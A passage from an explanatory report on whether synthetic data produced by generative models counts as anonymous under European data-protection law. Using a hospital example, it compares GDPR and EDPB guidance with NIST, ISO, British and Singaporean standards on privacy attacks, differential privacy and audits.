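| Inference: working out an unknown field | Attribute inference | Annamalai and colleagues' linear reconstruction |
| All three | Reconstruction of whole records | ReconSyn, and RAP-Rank, which uses accurate aggregate statistics |

The pairing gives a hospital's lawyers and engineers something concrete to test, but Ganev and De Cristofaro acknowledge that it is incomplete. A generator could withstand a differencing attack and still produce a unique combination of values that points to one person. Ganev and De Cristofaro also set no attack success rate above which data stops being anonymous, because the threshold depends on the context.

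Membership inference is the weakest match. In law, linkability means connecting a person's records in different datasets, such as a hospital file and an electoral register. Membership inference tries to determine whether a record the attacker already has was in the training set, and the Board's draft places it under No Inference. A hospital that used this table as a checklist would run a useful test but might record the result under the wrong heading. It might also never test whether outsiders can match synthetic records to other databases.

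Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that synthetic data without further protection is not sufficiently anonymous. They think differential privacy can reduce all three risks enough in suitable contexts, but that similarity metrics cannot, as they can miss exposed individuals. The first conclusion is too broad if it means that every such file is personal data. Some unprotected generators have resisted the attacks researchers tried, and European law requires a judgement about the particular data and recipient. The conclusion is more convincing if it means that calling a file synthetic doesn't show that it is anonymous.

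Legal scholars also disagree. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite some who would treat synthetic data as anonymous, and others who think it can be personal, coded or anonymous depending on how easily people can be identified from it.

### The case for judging by recipient

Suppose the hospital gives the company one synthetic file and keeps the generator on a secure computer. An attack that needs the generator's weights might succeed, but the company can't carry it out. If the legal test for the file depended on everything the generator could reveal, the company would have to treat the file as personal data even if nobody outside the hospital could identify a patient.

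*EDPS v SRB* supports judging the file by what the company itself can do. The draft guidelines give a similar example, in which a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. Because the institute decides how to use the extracts, the assessment considers the institute's own ability to identify patients. If the institute instead analysed the extracts on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's ability to identify patients would count for both of them, and the institute would have the duties of a processor, a party that handles personal data for someone else.

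*Context Is Not a Loophole* adds a practical warning that if the law makes anonymisation too unattractive, organisations will keep using personal data under more complicated and less transparent arrangements. *Anonymisation After SRB*, from the same series, welcomes the Board's acceptance of context but considers its framework too burdensome. The concern about burden seems fair for a small hospital, which may find it hard to list every possible recipient, estimate what each one knows and keep the assessment up to date.

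The main weakness of judging by recipient is that the data may reach other people. If the hospital publishes the file, it has to consider anyone who might download it, including people who know the patients well. A file shared with only one company can still leak. The Board recommends a safety margin because recipients may later gain access to new data or better methods.

Genetic data shows how hard it can be to limit the relevant background information. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that a hospital can keep a dataset away from a patient's relatives, but the relatives' DNA could still be used to identify the patient. A recipient might find a relative's genome in another database. This could matter for generators such as *HAPNEST*, which assemble synthetic genomes from segments of real ones.

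A data holder also cannot safely copy an assessment made for someone else. In May 2026, the EDPB sent the European Commission comments on plans to make Google share anonymised search data with competitors. It warned that the proposed measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances (Talus, 2026).

The two positions differ mostly over generators that outsiders cannot access. Anyone who can query a generator or obtain its weights could use that access in an attack, so a recipient-based assessment has to include the generator for those people. If outsiders have no access, testing the generator gives the hospital a margin of safety, but a successful attack on it doesn't prove that the released file is personal data for the company.

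### Proposed changes to European law

The European Commission has proposed changing the law through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to *When data relate to us*, by the digital rights network EDRi, the package would define personal data by whether the organisation holding it has the technical ability to identify people. EDRi fears that companies could escape the rules simply by claiming that they can't identify anyone.

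EDRi also reads *EDPS v SRB* as requiring an assessment of what anyone could reasonably do with the data. That reading is hard to reconcile with the judgment, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. EDRi's concern about unsupported claims is stronger, and the draft guidelines partly address it by requiring a documented assessment.

White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the GDPR's existing definition instead of the Commission's, and to add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). They must still negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, so for now a hospital has to plan under the existing definition.

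The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, suggest that developers consider synthetic data before collecting personal data from websites, or replace some of the real data with it afterwards. This is a way to use less personal data, but it doesn't mean that all synthetic data is anonymous.

### American and international standards

No technical standard determines whether a synthetic file is anonymous under European law. Most standards are voluntary, although a contract or a regulator can require an organisation to follow one.

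NIST's Special Publication 800-226, the final version of the guidelines that Near and Darais drafted, helps organisations judge claims about differential privacy. It explains that epsilon means little unless the privacy unit is also stated. The guarantee also depends on secure storage, who has access to the raw data, and correct software, and the publication warns about faults such as rounding errors in the added noise. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite it to show that using differential privacy involves many difficult decisions, including the choice of epsilon. The publication sets no maximum epsilon for synthetic data and does not require anyone to attack their own generator.

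NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025, provides a common vocabulary and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. Its privacy attacks include data reconstruction, membership inference, model extraction and property inference, which means learning something about the training set as a whole. For example, a competitor might estimate what share of a hospital's patients have a certain disease. The Board's opinion on AI models cites an earlier edition. The taxonomy describes attacks and defences but does not require anyone to test for them.

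ISO/IEC 27559, a voluntary international standard published in 2022, is a framework for removing identifying information from data. An organisation using it first examines who will receive the data and under what conditions, then what the data contains and how likely identification is. The organisation then reduces the risk if necessary and continues to manage it after the release. The framework covers deliberate attacks, accidental recognition and data breaches, but does not prescribe a set of machine-learning attacks to test. An older standard, ISO/IEC 20889, classifies techniques for removing identifying information, including synthetic data and differential privacy.

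ISO/IEC is still preparing a technical report specifically about synthetic data, TR 42103. Its *Overview of synthetic data in the context of AI systems* (2026) went to a vote as a committee draft on 16 February and is meant to describe concepts, methods, uses and considerations. An undated entry with the same title from DIN, the German standards body, gives the planned number as a draft technical report, which is a later stage. Neither entry shows a published version. The finished report will provide information, not requirements.

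Requirements might come later. Zonai, a Hungarian expert contributing to the work, hopes for a technical specification that a planned European standard could refer to. Zonai also wants rules on data quality, bias against under-represented groups, and reporting the carbon emissions from generating data.

The engineering association IEEE has run an industry group on synthetic data. Such a group can do early work toward a standard, but a hospital can't be certified against the group's discussions.

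### British and Singaporean guidance

British law uses essentially the same definition of personal data as EU law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces it, expects anonymisation to make the risk of identification "sufficiently remote". The ICO's guidance is not law, but an organisation that ignores it may find its decisions harder to defend.

The ICO recommends imagining a motivated intruder, a competent person with suitable resources who wants to identify someone. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that this test suits modern attacks better than a distance score, because an intruder can use public data, software and the generator's outputs. The test applies to every kind of generator. The ICO also suggests combining synthetic data with differential privacy to protect outliers and other vulnerable people.

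Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is more specific about testing. In a passage that Ganev and De Cristofaro quote, it warns that distance metrics alone are "known to be ineffective at protecting all privacy concerns" and describes membership inference as a valuable way to evaluate privacy. This is advice, and it does not tell banks which attack to use or what result is acceptable.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission published a proposed guide to generating synthetic data in 2024. It sets out five steps: understand the data, prepare it, generate the synthetic version, assess the risk of re-identification and manage any remaining risk. The guide covers singling out, linkability, inference and membership inference. Its practical advice is not binding, but it follows the whole process more closely than the general standards do. A hospital could use its steps as a work plan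 and the European criteria for the legal decision.

### Guidance on securing training data

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and FBI published non-binding joint advice with agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. This advice is separate from the American agencies' later accusations about distillation.

The advice is mainly about whether an organisation can trust its data. It recommends recording where data came from, using digital signatures to detect changes, encrypting data and restricting access to it. The threats it covers include poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The agencies also mention privacy techniques such as differential privacy but do not provide a test for leakage from synthetic data.

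These measures would help the company check that the hospital's file arrived unchanged. They would not show whether the generator had memorised a patient's data, because a file can carry a valid signature even if it leaks that data. They also might not detect a supplier that had deliberately tuned its generator to expose real images mixed with its output, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, because the supplier could sign that data too.

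### What the documents require of the hospital

The table compares the main expectations for a European hospital that makes a synthetic file and gives it to a company. The guidance in the third column is voluntary. The last column lists decisions that none of these documents sets a rule for.

| Issue | GDPR and EDPB guidance | Technical and national guidance | No fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Consider everyone who might obtain the data, and document the assessment | ISO/IEC 27559 covers attacks, accidents and breaches, and the ICO adds a motivated intruder | Which attacks every synthetic file must withstand |
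| Privacy parameters | Differential privacy counts as evidence for a model | NIST explains how to judge epsilon together with the privacy unit | A maximum epsilon |
| Audit | Test a model against current attacks and record the results | The FCA favours membership inference, and Singapore includes a risk assessment | A pass mark, or the false positive rate at which to report |
| Access to the generator | Assess direct access as well as queries | The security agencies recommend access controls | How many records or queries to allow |
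| Provenance | Record the sources of a model's training data | The security agencies recommend tracking and signatures | What details of the generator must accompany an anonymous file |
| Later reuse | Reassess the risk periodically | NIST explains how privacy loss adds up | When to retest after mixing the file with other data |

#### Choosing the privacy unit

The European draft compares datasets with and without a person's data. The second dataset leaves out all data relating to that person, even if it fills several rows. A hospital that treats each visit as a separate privacy unit therefore makes the wrong comparison for a patient with ten visits.

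Free text makes this harder, because one patient's notes may mention a relative's illness. The hospital would have to find such mentions or explain why the remaining risk is insignificant.

#### Deciding what to test

The hospital's audit should match what it releases. If a file goes only to the company, the hospital would run attacks that use only the outputs and consider what patient data the company already has. Canaries and attacks on the weights would add a safety margin. If the hospital also offers queries, it must test those. If it publishes the generator, a membership test on one file would clearly be inadequate.

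The hospital would also have to choose its own standard of success, because it could not look up whether a given result is acceptable. Suppose the best attack finds 5% of the patients in the source data at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The hospital would need to estimate how many people on a realistic list were patients, how often the attack would be right when it identified someone as a patient, and what harm could follow. The result might be tolerable for a file about broken arms but probably not for one about HIV, because an attacker could learn a sensitive diagnosis with considerable confidence.

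An authority could likewise accept differential privacy as important evidence and still ask why the hospital chose an epsilon of 8 instead of 2. The hospital could answer with the formal limit on membership inference, the results of its audit and the accuracy it would have lost at 2. These arguments are easier to examine if the hospital wrote them down before releasing the file.

#### Recording where the data came from

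The company should know which generator and software version produced the file, what the privacy guarantee covers and how the hospital tested it. Without these details, the company can't judge the claim of anonymity or respond if someone later finds a bug. The hospital can supply them under a contract, but the GDPR does not require them to come with a file that is truly anonymous.

The EU's AI Act will also require developers of high-risk AI systems, which can include diagnostic software, to manage the quality of their training data and document its origin. These rules don't yet apply to medical devices, and documenting the origin of a synthetic file doesn't prove that it leaks nothing.

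Consent can also be harder to enforce when a dataset's history is missing. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite an argument by Whitney and Norman that synthetic data can be used to get around consent and hide where data came from. The US Federal Trade Commission relies on violations of consent when it asks companies to delete models. If a company trained its model on synthetic patient records, it may be difficult to link the model to the patients who never consented.

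#### Releasing and reusing the data again

If the hospital publishes a new file every year, it must assume that an attacker can compare them. The draft guidelines note that attacks often combine several sets of statistics from the same original data. Each file might pass a test on its own even if the series as a whole exposes someone. Without differential privacy to limit the total privacy loss, the hospital has to test the files by attacking them together.

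New methods may also turn anonymous data into personal data years after its release. Whoever controls the data would then have to comply with the GDPR again, but a hospital, for example, cannot recall every copy of a file it has published. Differential privacy has a practical advantage because its limit on privacy loss also covers future attacks.

If the company mixes the synthetic file with its own patients' records, which are personal data, the Board's opinion on AI models applies to the resulting model even if the hospital's file is anonymous. The company then needs to test the finished model, not just the synthetic file, because Li and colleagues showed that adding generated data can make the real records easier to detect.

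A competitor that obtains the file might also use it to copy the generator's general abilities. The GDPR protects people, so it gives the hospital no remedy when no personal data is involved. The hospital would have to rely on its contract with the company, on trade secret law or on keeping the file from the competitor.
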